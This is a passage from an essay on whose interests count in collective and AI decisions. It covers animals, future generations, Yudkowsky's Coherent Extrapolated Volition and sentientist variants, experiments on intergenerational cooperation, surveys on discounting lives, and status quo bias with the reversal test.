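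Defenders of the intuition can reply that "neutral" may mean "incomparable" rather than "equally good". A world with Dora would then be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a world without her. A student might likewise find careers in law and music incomparable, and a slightly higher salary for lawyers wouldn't settle the choice. Incomparability removes the contradiction, because C can be better than B while neither is comparable with A. Other objections remain, such as Elliott Thornley's argument that cases in which one person splits into two are a problem for views that make a range of welfare levels neutral in this way.

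Incomparability wouldn't justify ignoring extra people in any case. Suppose Ed, who is alive today, has a welfare of 50 in worlds A and B. Dora doesn't exist in A and has 20 in B. In a fourth world, D, Ed has 40 and Dora has 80. D seems better overall than B, because Ed loses 10 and Dora gains 60. So if D were worse than A, B would be worse than A too. But A and B are incomparable, so B isn't worse than A, and neither is D. Yet D differs from A only by a loss to Ed and a supposedly neutral addition. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out a real harm.

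An analyst who counted only Ed would say that D is worse than A, but someone who thinks the worlds are incomparable would have to disagree. The intuition that adding people is neutral therefore supports counting only the living if "neutral" means exactly equal. Broome's argument rules out that version of the intuition.

### Interests without agency

The non-identity problem matters less for an animal that is already alive. A caged hen will exist whether or not the farmer moves her to a larger cage, and the move can make her better off. On Tännsjö's own account, she has a stake in the decision.

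Chickens bred for meat usually live only a few weeks, though, so a law that takes effect next year will apply to birds that haven't hatched. The law may change which birds farmers breed, and then the non-identity problem returns. A farmer could say that the birds owe their lives to the farm, but that reply is weak if their lives contain more suffering than good, as Zeke's would. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, report that animals in factory farms suffer substantially for most of their lives.

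Whether animals can be affected parties then depends on what gives anyone a claim to be counted. Horta and Rozas start from sentience, the capacity to have good or bad experiences. Philosophers have long accepted that sentience is enough for moral consideration, though they disagree about whether anything else is. If the all-affected principle protects interests, it is hard to see why it should protect only human ones. Even people who think a pig's pain matters less than equally severe human pain have to give it some weight.

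Views based on agency give a different answer. Lawyers and philosophers have a similar disagreement about rights. On the will theory, a right is a kind of control, so its holder must be able to demand that others respect it or release them from that duty. A cow can't do either, and people in 2300 can't make demands of us or release us. On the interest theory, a right protects something that matters to its holder, even if the holder can't claim it.

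Lagerspetz takes the agency view of voting and limits the all-affected principle to competent adults. If parliament appoints someone to speak for the unborn, the unborn still haven't taken part, because they can't authorise the appointment. Lagerspetz thinks such an appointment might lead to better decisions, but doesn't see it as something the unborn have a right to.

Lagerspetz contrasts this with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's discourse principle, under which a rule is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a rational discussion. The discussion can be hypothetical, so it can include future people. For example, we can ask what rules on nuclear waste someone in 2300 could reasonably accept. Asking this about a cow is much harder, because a cow that could discuss farming policy would be a very different animal.

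The agency view gives a good reason not to let cows vote, but it doesn't show that their suffering shouldn't count, since children's interests count even though they can't vote.

### Speaking for someone who cannot object

If animals and future people are entitled to be counted, someone else has to speak for them. Setälä describes one way to do this, which the political theorist Michael Saward calls a representative claim. A person publicly states what a group needs without having been elected by that group. Young climate activists do this when they speak for future generations. Others can then question whether the claim is accurate.

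The people the activists describe can't take part, which makes it easier to misrepresent them. Setälä notes that politicians could appeal to future generations to defend a liveable environment, to preserve disputed cultural values, or even to rebuild an empire. Animals' behaviour at least gives us some evidence of what they prefer. If a farmer says that hens prefer to stay in the barn, we can open the door and see whether they go outside. But we would still have to decide how to weigh a hen's wish to go outside against the price of eggs.

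Robert Goodin has suggested a more modest way to represent nature, through ordinary voters. Some people care so much about an animal or a forest that they treat its interests as part of their own. Its interests are then "encapsulated" in theirs and influence the result when they vote. Nobody has to claim that the animal or forest authorized them to represent it, but its interests lose this influence if people stop caring.

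A formal guardian could offer more protection, but Otten identifies a tension between effectiveness and democratic legitimacy. An official who can only advise parliament raises few worries about legitimacy but may achieve very little. One who can veto laws could be much more effective, but voters may reasonably question his right to block their laws. Otten argues that such a veto can still be legitimate if the theories about whom to include also cover future people.

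In *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, Rose (2016) thinks we can't avoid making decisions for later generations, because we will always affect them. Rose recommends a "reflective paternalism", which means accepting that we have this power and thinking carefully about how to use it. This seems better than pretending that an appointed guardian gives the unborn a voice of their own.

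### The problem of numbers

Even if we found perfect guardians, we would still have to decide how much influence to give them. About 8 billion people are alive today, and other groups that might count are far larger. Horta and Rozas give estimates of how many animals are killed each year for human use. For wild animals, the Smithsonian Institution has estimated that some 10 quintillion insects are alive, though we don't know how many kinds of insect are sentient. As for future people, if the population stays at 8 billion and everyone lives for 80 years, roughly 100 million people will be born each year.

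| Group | Rough number | For each person alive today |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 1 |
| Land vertebrates killed each year | over 80 billion | over 10 |
| Aquatic vertebrates killed each year | 2 trillion | 250 |
| Sentient invertebrates killed each year | up to several tens of trillions | up to several thousand |
| Insects alive, mostly wild | 10 quintillion | over 1 billion |
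| People born in the next million years | 100 trillion | 12,500 |

The figures for animals killed are yearly totals, so they can't be compared directly with the number of people alive at one time. The figure for future people could be far too high if humanity dies out soon, or far too low, since Baum expects Earth to stay habitable for much longer than a million years.

Suppose each individual gets one vote and guardians vote for those who can't. If every living person opposed a proposal, it would still pass if guardians cast more than 55% of the 80 billion land animals' votes for it. If the 100 trillion future people had votes instead of the animals, the threshold would be just over 50.004%, so unanimous opposition from living people would barely raise it above half. The guardians would be living people too, so in practice a few people would have almost all the power.

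Tännsjö shows that giving votes in proportion to stakes gets complicated when the choice determines who exists. He imagines one policy under which 10 billion people will live very happily, and another under which 11 billion different people will have lives that are barely worth living. If we appoint guardians only for the people who will actually be born, the guardians will be satisfied whichever policy we choose. If we appoint guardians for everybody who might be born, with one vote each, the 11 billion win.

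Each possible person could instead have votes in proportion to how good his or her life would be. If a very happy life is worth 80 votes and a barely worthwhile one is worth 1, then 10 billion very happy people would beat 11 billion people with barely worthwhile lives by 800 billion votes to 11 billion. But 801 billion people with barely worthwhile lives would beat the happy population. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö is willing to accept it, though he recognises that many people are not. We could avoid it by giving less weight to the interests of people with poor lives, but that would build another moral view into the voting rule.

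Including wild animals would raise equally difficult questions. Horta and Rozas point out that in a stable population, an average of about one offspring per parent survives to adulthood. Many species produce huge numbers of young, most of which die soon after birth. If every animal counted equally, many of those counted would be newly hatched fish and insects. Horta and Rozas also think that global warming could greatly increase the number of land animals by making cold regions more habitable, and that many of these animals would suffer more than they enjoyed life. Someone who thought their lives were good on balance might welcome the same change, so an estimate of climate damage could depend heavily on this judgment.

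Baum notes that AI systems could outnumber people because they are easy to copy. If such systems otherwise deserved to be counted, he thinks it would arguably be unjust to exclude them just to avoid being outvoted, as South Africa's white minority excluded the black majority under apartheid. The same reasoning would apply to animals and future people. Their numbers are a reason to think carefully about how much weight to give them, but don't show that the weight should be zero.

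Even a small weight can have large effects. If each of the 80 billion land animals counted a tenth as much as a person, together they would count as much as all living people. For the two trillion aquatic animals, a weight of 0.004 would be enough. Anyone who rejects a weight of zero therefore has to choose another number, and small differences in that number could change many decisions. Equal weights are a substantive choice too, because they could leave living people with almost no influence.

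Tännsjö makes one more remark that could seem to favour a short list. If we can't include everyone affected, he says, it might be better to include none, because including only some people may create a bias towards them. Take again the policy that gives 100 users 1 unit each and costs 40 non-users 5 units each, and suppose that it also gives 1,000 people born later 1 unit each. We can set non-identity aside and simply add up the units:

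| Who counts | Total if later people gain 1 unit each | Total if later people lose 1 unit each |
|---|---|---|
| Users | +100 | +100 |
| Users and non-users | −100 | −100 |
| Everyone | +900 | −1,100 |

Adding only the non-users turns the right answer into the wrong one if the later people gain, but corrects the company's mistake if they lose. The result depends on whether the people we add have similar interests to those we still leave out. Neighbours who suffer from pollution today often want the same thing as people who will suffer from it later. But if two countries share an underground water reserve, asking the second country's farmers may add more votes for draining it.

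Tännsjö's warning about bias is therefore reasonable, but including nobody isn't a realistic alternative. Someone still has to make the decision, and that person's own preferences may determine it. The warning also applies to the usual practice, which includes some affected parties and leaves out the rest.

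## Will the people who are counted protect those who are not?

A designer accused of giving animals and future people zero weight can reply that these groups still count indirectly, because the people who are counted care about them. How well this protects them depends on how much those people care, or would care if they thought about it properly.

### Leaving it to reflection

The most ambitious version of this reply comes from a proposal for superintelligent AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such an AI should act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and had thought for longer.

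Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky's later explanation, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice when the fridge has only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because your friend would ask for it if they knew. An AI running CEV would do this for much larger gaps in knowledge, modelling what each person would want if they had all the AI's information, more time to consider arguments and a better understanding of themselves. It would then act only where most of these improved wishes agree. For example, if nearly everyone wanted to avoid being killed by a rogue AI but disagreed about pizza toppings, the AI would prevent the killing and let people choose their own toppings.

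The list of people whose wishes the AI extrapolates contains every human alive at the time. Yudkowsky considers why it shouldn't contain all mammals, and his first answer goes roughly as follows:

1. If we ought to care about mammals, humans would realise this on reflection, and the AI would protect mammals on their behalf.
2. If we ought not to, an AI that gave mammals a share in the decision would be acting on a mistake that we had made permanent.
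3. So leaving mammals off the list loses nothing if they matter and avoids a lasting mistake if they don't.

The worry about lasting mistakes is reasonable. If only humans are counted at first, they can add animals later, but if animals are counted from the start and outnumber humans, the humans may be unable to remove them.

The first step is much more doubtful. Yudkowsky supports it with a theory of ethics on which "right" means, roughly, what we would want after ideal reflection. On this theory, if humans reflected properly and still didn't care about mammals, it was never right to include them. Someone who thinks a hen's suffering is bad whatever humans conclude will reject the theory. The reason for a human-only list therefore depends on a contested ethical view, so the list lacks neutrality of justification.

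Yudkowsky's second answer is that extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences. He imagines them outvoting humans and choosing a world in which they rule like gods over other animals that suffer. Even someone who cared deeply about animals could regret having included them. (He also has a third answer, which is that living humans are the easiest group to agree on.)

Under CEV, a minority who care about animals could protect them, because Yudkowsky wants strong preferences to count for more than weak ones. Suppose 950 people in a group of 1,000 would each gain 1 unit from a practice that hurts animals, and the other 50 would each mind it as much as a personal loss of 25 units. The total is 950 − 1,250 = −300, so the practice stops. Yudkowsky expects a small minority to be enough, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could meet people's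 needs.

People who are counted might plausibly protect animals raised for meat if the AI could make the same steak without a cow. The forum discussion *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post ASI futures* raises a harder case, in which some people, even after reflection, might want to live in a natural landscape with real, unmodified animals. Many wild animals suffer a great deal, so these people would want something that involves suffering even though they are not cruel.

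Giving extra influence to strong preferences can also backfire. Yudkowsky borrowed a bargaining model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which, if the talks fail, one participant chosen at random decides alone. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg. If 1% of people wanted to create a hell for everyone else, they would have a 1% chance of doing it whenever talks failed, so they could demand enormous concessions for agreeing not to. Yudkowsky now rejects this random choice as the starting point for bargaining.

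The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a related argument in 2019, summarised in Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, about the preferences people already have. People care to some extent about animals' well-being, and an AI would plan further ahead than people do, so an AI that satisfied human preferences might protect animals well enough. Russell also thinks it is hard to argue that humans should build an AI that cares about animals directly, since it would care about them more than humans do. This is a fair point about what humans have reason to build, but if Russell is right, animals would get less protection through human preferences than they would if their own preferences were counted.

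### Only men, or only the chief executive

Moret imagines two other versions of CEV, one in which the AI extrapolates only men's wishes and one in which it extrapolates only those of the chief executive whose company built it. Yudkowsky's first answer seems to work just as well for both. If women's interests matter, men who knew more and thought for longer would realise this, and the AI would look after women on men's behalf. If the chief executive ought to care about the rest of us, the AI would discover that too.

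Hardly anyone would accept either version. Moret's explanation allows that men might, on reflection, conclude that women's interests matter exactly as much as their own. But there is a real chance that they wouldn't, and women would then have no other protection, because the AI would consider their interests only as far as men cared about them. Animals are in the same position under the human-only version.

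Yudkowsky recognises that his first two answers about mammals would equally support a list containing only the people who worked on the project. By the same reasoning, those people could be wrong to include everyone else, they would realise on reflection if they should, and strangers' extrapolated wishes might contain "some spectacular horror". He therefore relies on his third answer to explain why the list should include all living humans and no one else.

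Yudkowsky doesn't completely trust human reflection either. In what he calls the "selfish bastards" problem, 90% of humanity would happily own artificial beings as slaves, even after ideal reflection. His possible remedy is to let the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors approve or reject the result of everyone's CEV. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject the new result too, the AI shuts down. The artificial beings have no vote at any stage, so their protection depends on the contributors being kinder than the rest of humanity.

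Moret also sees a tension in Yudkowsky's view that it is important to leave animals out. Presumably it matters because including them would change what the AI does, but in that case human reflection is not a perfect substitute for including them. A defender could answer that the change might be for the worse, since animals may want terrible things once their preferences are extrapolated. That is a coherent reason to exclude them, but it relies on a prediction about what animals would want rather than on trust that people will look after them.

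Moret thinks exclusion is riskier for animals than it would be for women or a company's employees, because people tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them. Factory farming is some evidence of how little people care about other animals. If men treated women the way farms treat chickens, we would be much less confident that men's reflection would protect women, and Moret thinks we should be similarly wary of relying on humans' reflection to protect animals.

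People who have neglected a group's interests can still come to protect them. Men once denied women the vote almost everywhere and later changed their minds. Ideal reflection should also remove some of the ignorance and habit that keep cruel practices going. But women helped change men's minds by arguing and campaigning, and hens can't do either.

It may also be easier to cause enormous suffering by accident among non-humans than among humans. Copying a digital mind could take few resources, and wild animals can suffer for generations without anyone doing anything to them. It would often be hard to tell whether an unfamiliar kind of mind was suffering. Moret fears that a civilisation spreading through space could create such suffering on an astronomical scale. Even a small chance that humans would neglect this suffering is therefore a strong reason to change whose preferences are counted.

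### Giving every sentient being a share

Moret's alternative is sentientist CEV, in which the AI extrapolates the wishes of all sentient beings. It would build a detailed model of a squirrel's mind, as it would of a person's, and work out what the squirrel would want if it knew more and could reason better, without changing the actual squirrel. Moret would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because wrongly excluding one could do serious harm.

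It is unclear whether there is any fact about what a squirrel would want after studying moral philosophy. Moret replies that humans also lack the abilities they would need to work out their own extrapolated wishes. That is true, but people have opinions about what would improve their judgement, such as being less angry or better informed. A squirrel seems to have no such opinions, so the AI's designers would have to decide what counts as an improvement for it.

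Moret answers the worry that predators would bring violent preferences with them by pointing out that their victims would be counted too. The wish to avoid terrible suffering is probably among the strongest any animal has, and an outcome with a vast number of victims would go against that wish in every one of them. This makes a world of universal predation unlikely, though it doesn't show what the extrapolated animals would choose instead.

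Beings that don't exist yet need a more careful rule. If the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create trillions of digital minds with very simple wishes and satisfy those. Moret therefore proposes that the AI act for the beings that exist at the time and add new ones as they come into existence. The beings already counted would, in effect, decide who was added.

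This rule prevents the trick, but it gives future people only limited protection. A woman born in 2300 would get her share in 2300, when the nuclear waste her ancestors buried cheaply was already leaking into her drinking water. Until then, she would have to rely on the goodwill of people who lived before her, as she would under Yudkowsky's version. Moret's proposal helps future beings most when the harm can still be stopped.

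Moret doesn't conclude that a developer should necessarily attempt it. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then misjudge whether they were suffering. A programming error could make the AI do the opposite of what every sentient being wanted. People who preferred the human-only version might also react so strongly against the attempt that animals ended up worse off. These risks are reasons to be careful about including animals, but they don't make humans any more likely to protect animals.

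### What people leave for the next group

Researchers can observe what people do for strangers who come after them and can't repay them, though nobody can yet observe what people would want after ideal reflection. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) reports on a game designed to observe how people treat such strangers.

Groups of five people played one after another, each group standing for a generation. The first group had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance that another would follow. A selfish player would always take 20, because later groups could do nothing about it.

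When everyone chose individually, most people (68%) took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation had refilled, and no refilled pools were left by the fourth generation. The researchers then let each group vote. Each of the five members proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, which is the middle proposal when all five are ranked. With voting, all 20 pools survived in every generation.

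Simple arithmetic helps explain the difference. Suppose cooperators take 10 units, everyone else takes 20, and groups of five form at random. Without a vote, one person taking 20 is enough to ruin the pool, so all five must cooperate, whereas a vote needs only three cooperators. If 68% of people are cooperators, a group has five of them only about 15% of the time ($0.68^5$), but at least three about 81% of the time. Voting also seems to have made people more generous, since the share of cooperators rose to 88%, which makes a cooperative majority about 99% likely. Hauser and colleagues think some people were willing to hold back only if they knew the others would too.

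This is good evidence for leaving protection to the people who are counted. The later groups had no vote, and present players still gave up half of what they could have taken. But the players' concern did much less to protect later groups when the vote did not bind everyone. In another version, three of the five players had to follow a vote among themselves, while the other two took whatever they liked. The researchers used players' choices to simulate thousands of longer games, and only 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. They compare this version to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that was only partly binding.

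The game also made generosity unusually worthwhile. With an 80% chance of continuing, a group could expect four more generations to follow, which could share 200 units if they all cooperated too. A player with the deciding vote gave up 10 units to make this possible, which is worth doing if she values a unit for later players at least 0.05 times as much as a unit for herself (0.05 × 200 = 10). If she also counts her four companions' lost earnings in full, the sacrifice is 50 units and the threshold rises to 0.25. So the players could save every pool while caring much less about later groups than about themselves.

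People became less generous when they had to give up more. Each time the researchers lowered the amount a group could safely take by 10 units, a pool's chance of surviving fell by about 15 percentage points, although voting still worked much better than individual choice. The players also knew exactly how much they could take without harming anyone, whereas people deciding how much carbon to emit don't have a comparable number that everyone accepts.

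Later experiments suggest that the good result depends on the setting. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020), groups could contribute their own money to something that would benefit only later groups. They seldom contributed enough when members could not punish one another, and punishment solved only part of the problem. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), some players had a 50% chance of receiving the resource themselves in the next generation. This generally made them more cooperative, so some of what looks like concern for the future may be concern for one's own future, which would not help the woman born in 2300.

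Groups may also care more about people who are missing if somebody reminds them. In Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues' *Negotiating with the future* (2016), groups of three chose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for later groups. When one member had the job of representing an imaginary future generation, 60% of participants chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% when nobody did. The representative was an ordinary participant with no special knowledge of what future people would want. The future group's interests counted for more because the people in the room discussed them, and a designer could arrange such a discussion fairly easily.

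### How many later lives equal one today?

Surveys can cover much longer periods. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed about 3,000 American households on government programs to control deadly pollution. In a typical question, respondents chose between a program that would save 100 lives now and one that would save 200 lives in 25 years at the same cost. The researchers varied the numbers and dates to find out when people would switch programs.

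For the median respondent, saving one life today was as good as saving 2.3 lives in five years, six in 25 years or about 45 in 100 years. We can turn these answers into weights by dividing one life by the number of later lives that equal it:

| When the later lives are saved | Later lives equal to one today | Weight of each later life |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| In 25 years | 6 | 0.17 |
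| In 100 years | 45 | 0.02 |

A weight of 0.02 is above zero, but it is low enough to change some decisions. If a government could save either one life today or 30 lives in a century, the median respondent would choose the one life today.

Respondents disagreed a lot around these medians. Even when the later program would save 7,000 lives in 100 years, 47% preferred to save 100 now, while about 10% would choose the later program even if it saved fewer people than the present one. Following the majority could therefore give quite different results from averaging everyone's weights.

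These answers may also understate how much people care. Among those who always chose the present when the alternative was 25 or 50 years away, 31% said that technological progress would provide other ways to save people later. Someone can believe this and still think that all lives matter equally. About 32% said, in effect, that one should live day by day, which sounds more like indifference.

When the later program was at least 25 years away, people with children under 18 favoured the present more strongly than others did. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still children. Concern for one's own children can therefore compete with concern for people born later, so it may not protect them.

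The results are very different when researchers mention generations instead of dates. In *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) asked nearly 10,000 British adults to choose between policies with different benefits for their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. For both life-saving health policies and flood defences, only a minority chose the policy that most benefited their own generation.

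Graham and colleagues also describe an American survey by the psychologist Shane Frederick. People had to choose between saving 300 lives in their own generation and saving 100 in each of three generations, and 80% chose the equal split. If these people were simply adding up weighted lives, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights they gave to a life in their children's and grandchildren's generations, then

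$$100 + 100a + 100b \geq 300$$

so $a$ and $b$ must average at least 1. Cropper's median respondent gave a life saved in 25 years a weight of only 0.17.

These answers don't establish that Americans value their grandchildren's generation at least as much as their own. Both programs save 300 lives, so someone who valued all lives equally might choose the even split because it seemed fair. Many members of "your children's generation" are also already alive, and a question about them makes us think of people we know. But Frederick also found no preference for people living now when he asked in many other ways.

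The wording matters just as much when people are asked about money. Frederick and Daniel Read asked people what sum in 30 years would be as good as $100 today, and the median answer was $10,000. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median answer was $50. A dollar in 30 years is therefore worth either one cent or 50 cents today, depending on which question people are asked. The very wide range of discount rates that Baum cites comes mostly from studies of how people value their own future money, so it is also weak evidence about their concern for strangers.

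A designer could badly misjudge people's attitude to the future by inferring it from short-term choices. Cropper's respondents discounted lives saved in five years at 16.8% a year. At that rate, one life today would outweigh almost 20 million lives in 100 years. When the researchers asked directly about 100 years, the median respondent equated one life today with 45 lives then.

### Human lives against animal lives

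The evidence on whether people will protect animals is less encouraging. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks and colleagues asked adults and children aged five to nine whom to save when they couldn't save everyone. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs or 100 pigs. If they were weighing lives against each other, they gave a dog's life less than a hundredth of the weight of a human's. Children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's.

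The researchers take this as a sign that people learn to put humans so far ahead of animals as they grow up. Yudkowsky could say that reflection might undo this view. But adults know more than five-year-olds and have thought for longer, so someone else could say that growing up corrects a childish mistake. We can't tell from the experiment which of these is right, and a designer who predicted the result of ideal reflection would have to take a side.

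A refusal to trade a human life for any number of dogs doesn't show how people would weigh a hen's suffering against the price of eggs. Shoppers buy large quantities of meat and eggs from factory farms, but in 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved a law that banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Many of those voters had presumably been buying such eggs. As in Hauser's game, people showed more concern when deciding on a rule for everyone than when making individual choices. An AI that learned from shopping records would therefore give hens less weight than one that learned from votes.

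People may also apply different moral rules to animals. Lucius Caviola and colleagues, in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (2021), found that people were more willing to harm a few animals to save a larger number of animals than to do the same to humans. So even someone who cares a lot about animals might support a policy that sacrifices some of them for others, while refusing to treat people that way. A single number for how much an animal matters wouldn't capture this difference.

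Concern for animals doesn't reliably grow with the number at risk, either. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. People who were told the plan would save 2,000 birds offered $80 on average, compared with $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. That is 4 cents a bird for the smallest number and about 0.04 cents for the largest. People may have been offering money to deal with the problem in general, without thinking of each bird separately. The same thing happens when users care about "the neighbours" as a single group, but it matters more for animals because there are so many of them.

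Cropper's respondents paid more attention to numbers. The more lives the later program saved for each life saved today, the more people chose it. But nearly half of the respondents would still save 100 people today rather than 70 times as many a century from now.

### How much weight gets through

The evidence suggests that people give the next generation or two an effective weight well above zero, and perhaps close to equal weight when they divide benefits openly between generations. For strangers a century away, the best direct estimate here is about 0.02, though it is low partly because people are optimistic about technology. Adults seem to give an animal's life a weight below 0.01 when a human life is at stake. There is no good basis for applying that figure to decisions about cages or egg prices, where the human loss is much smaller.

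Part of this variation is real, because people can reasonably care about a grandchild, a stranger in 2100 and a hen to different degrees. The rest comes from the method, because people answer differently depending on whether they choose alone or vote on a rule for everyone, and whether they read "in 100 years" or "your grandchildren's generation". A designer can cite these results to defend leaving absent parties off the list, but only if the system collects people's concern for them. Even then, the choice of question can change the weight of a later life from 0.17 to 1 with the same people on the list.

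## Does leaving absent parties out favour the status quo?

A car company that learns only from its passengers is doing what most companies already do. Some critics say that leaving people out seems neutral only because designers are used to it. Others say that it biases decisions towards existing arrangements. Either claim could be true without the other, because the first is about psychology and the second is about results.

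### Why leaving someone out feels like doing nothing

Status quo bias means favouring an option because it is the existing or default one. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested for it by giving people the same hypothetical choices in different wordings. For example, they asked how a highway safety commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Some people saw four possible splits with no further information. Others read that the commission currently spent 70% on cars, and chose between keeping that split and moving to one of the other three.

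Six of the questions had four options each. For 17 of these 24 options, people chose the option most often when it was the status quo, less often when there was no status quo, and least often when another option was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in real decisions. Harvard employees tended to stay with the health plan they had first picked, even when a more attractive one was available.

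In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the questions with 311 Americans, and then four with another 316. The bias was clearest in the highway budget question, where the odds of someone choosing a given split were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the current split as when another was. The bias also appeared in questions about investments and college jobs, though less consistently. It hardly appeared when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered. Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the colour takes one word to the dealer and carries no risk, while changing jobs may mean moving house for a post that turns out badly. Some of what looks like bias may therefore be sensible caution.

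Keeping the status quo usually means doing nothing, so these experiments don't show whether people are attached to the present arrangement or just prefer not to act. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated these explanations by describing situations in which things would change unless somebody acted.

In one study, twenty students read five sets of stories and ranked how bad the people in them would feel. In one story, Frank's investment manager asks whether he objects to switching his shares to another company's. He doesn't object, and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had kept his old shares. Henry gets a similar offer, objects, and misses out on the same amount by keeping his shares. So Frank's investments changed although he did nothing, while Henry had to act to keep his. Across the five sets, fourteen students usually expected the person in Henry's position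 to feel worse, and only four usually expected the opposite.

In a second experiment, 50 students chose between pairs of options, such as two student loans with different repayment terms. Ritov and Baron varied which option was the current one and, separately, which option the student would get by doing nothing. When only the result of doing nothing varied, students sometimes changed their choice, and 72% of those changes favoured doing nothing. When only the current option varied, 51% of the changes favoured it, which is about what chance would produce. That figure rose to 62% in versions where students had to act whichever option they wanted.

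A third experiment set the two tendencies against each other. In 27% of cases, the 25 students let a change take away the option they had preferred. In only 10% of cases, they objected to a change in order to keep an option they had liked less. These were small groups of students at one university, but Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, also found an overall preference for inaction in most of their later experiments.

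Ritov and Baron explain this by suggesting that people treat inaction as the norm. People judge an action by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise, but tend to see inaction as neutral whatever its outcome. The usual practice of leaving people out fits this explanation because it requires no action. A developer that trains a chatbot on its users' ratings excludes non-users just by not collecting theirs. To include them, someone has to propose a survey, find the money and defend the results.

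Suppose one company surveys a whole town and then deletes the answers from non-customers, while another surveys only its customers. Both end up with the same data, but only the first seems to have snubbed the rest of the town.

Inaction can also change who is left out. Suppose a company surveys all 1,000 users of its software, which affects nobody else. Employers then start using it to screen a million job applicants. If the company keeps surveying the same 1,000 people, it will hear from only about one in a thousand of the people the software affects. As with Frank's investments, the arrangement has changed without the company doing anything. Someone attached to the old arrangement, in which everyone affected had a say, would want to add the applicants, while someone who prefers not to act would leave the survey alone.

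None of these experiments asked people whose preferences to count, so applying their results here is an inference, though a natural one. If the inference is right, the feeling that leaving people out is neutral is only weak evidence that it is neutral.

As a remedy, Ritov and Baron suggest requiring a decision either way. A developer could list the groups its product affects and have someone mark each one "in" or "out", with a reason. Leaving non-users out would then take as much effort as including them. It might also help to make clear who is responsible for the people affected. In earlier work that Ritov and Baron cite, people preferred action to inaction when they saw the decision-maker as responsible for those affected.

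### Reversing the question

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check for status quo bias in moral arguments. Its main example is a safe technology for raising human intelligence, which many people think would have bad consequences overall. The test asks whether these people think lowering intelligence would be good instead. Most would say no, so they must think the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Only a few of the possible levels can be peaks of this kind, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present level were one. Anyone who rejects a change in both directions should therefore explain why the present level is better than those near it. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

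We can apply the same test to the list of people whose preferences count. Suppose a chatbot company learns from all its users, and a manager proposes counting only those who pay. Many people would object that the chatbot's behaviour affects free users too. Another manager proposes surveying non-users, and the same people object again. But the chatbot also affects some non-users, such as a job applicant whose CV it screens. The reason for keeping free users on the list is also a reason for adding the applicant, so the objectors need some other reason to leave the applicant out. A person in 1900 who opposed both taking the vote from poor men and giving it to women would also have needed a further reason.

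The test also works for weights. If a non-user's weight is zero, lowering it would mean counting harm to that person as a benefit, which almost everyone would reject. Anyone who also opposes raising it to 0.1 needs to explain why zero is the right weight. A defender could answer that zero is right for someone the company owes nothing. That explains why the weight should be exactly zero, but most people think companies owe strangers at least some care not to harm them.

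Bostrom and Ord consider several ways to pass the test, and most of them have a counterpart here:

- **Transition costs.** The metric system may be better than American units, but switching could cost the United States more than it would gain. Surveying non-users costs money too, though often not very much. At $90 an hour, the highest rate in the five-country study of AI preferences, an hour with each of 1,000 people would cost $90,000 in pay. That could be too much for a small start-up but not for a leading AI company.
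- **Selection.** Evolution has probably given us hearts of about the right size for our bodies. Someone could similarly argue that competition has taught companies whom to listen to. But Bostrom and Ord note that evolution selects for reproduction rather than well-being, and markets select for profit. The survival of the usual practice is evidence that it pays, which is a different matter from treating people well.
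- **Risk.** Adding a group could make decisions much worse, for example if a few guardians cast trillions of votes for insects. Uncertainty isn't enough, though, because a change can also turn out better than anyone hoped. The expected losses have to be larger than the expected gains.

A defender can also appeal to the ability to state a preference. This is a real distinction, and it explains why someone might include every person who can answer and no one else. But it can't justify including only users, because non-users can state preferences too.

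Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test, which takes costs and risks into account. They imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and that people use a permanent treatment to cancel its effect. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than before unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to put poison back in the water to prevent this, which suggests that the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

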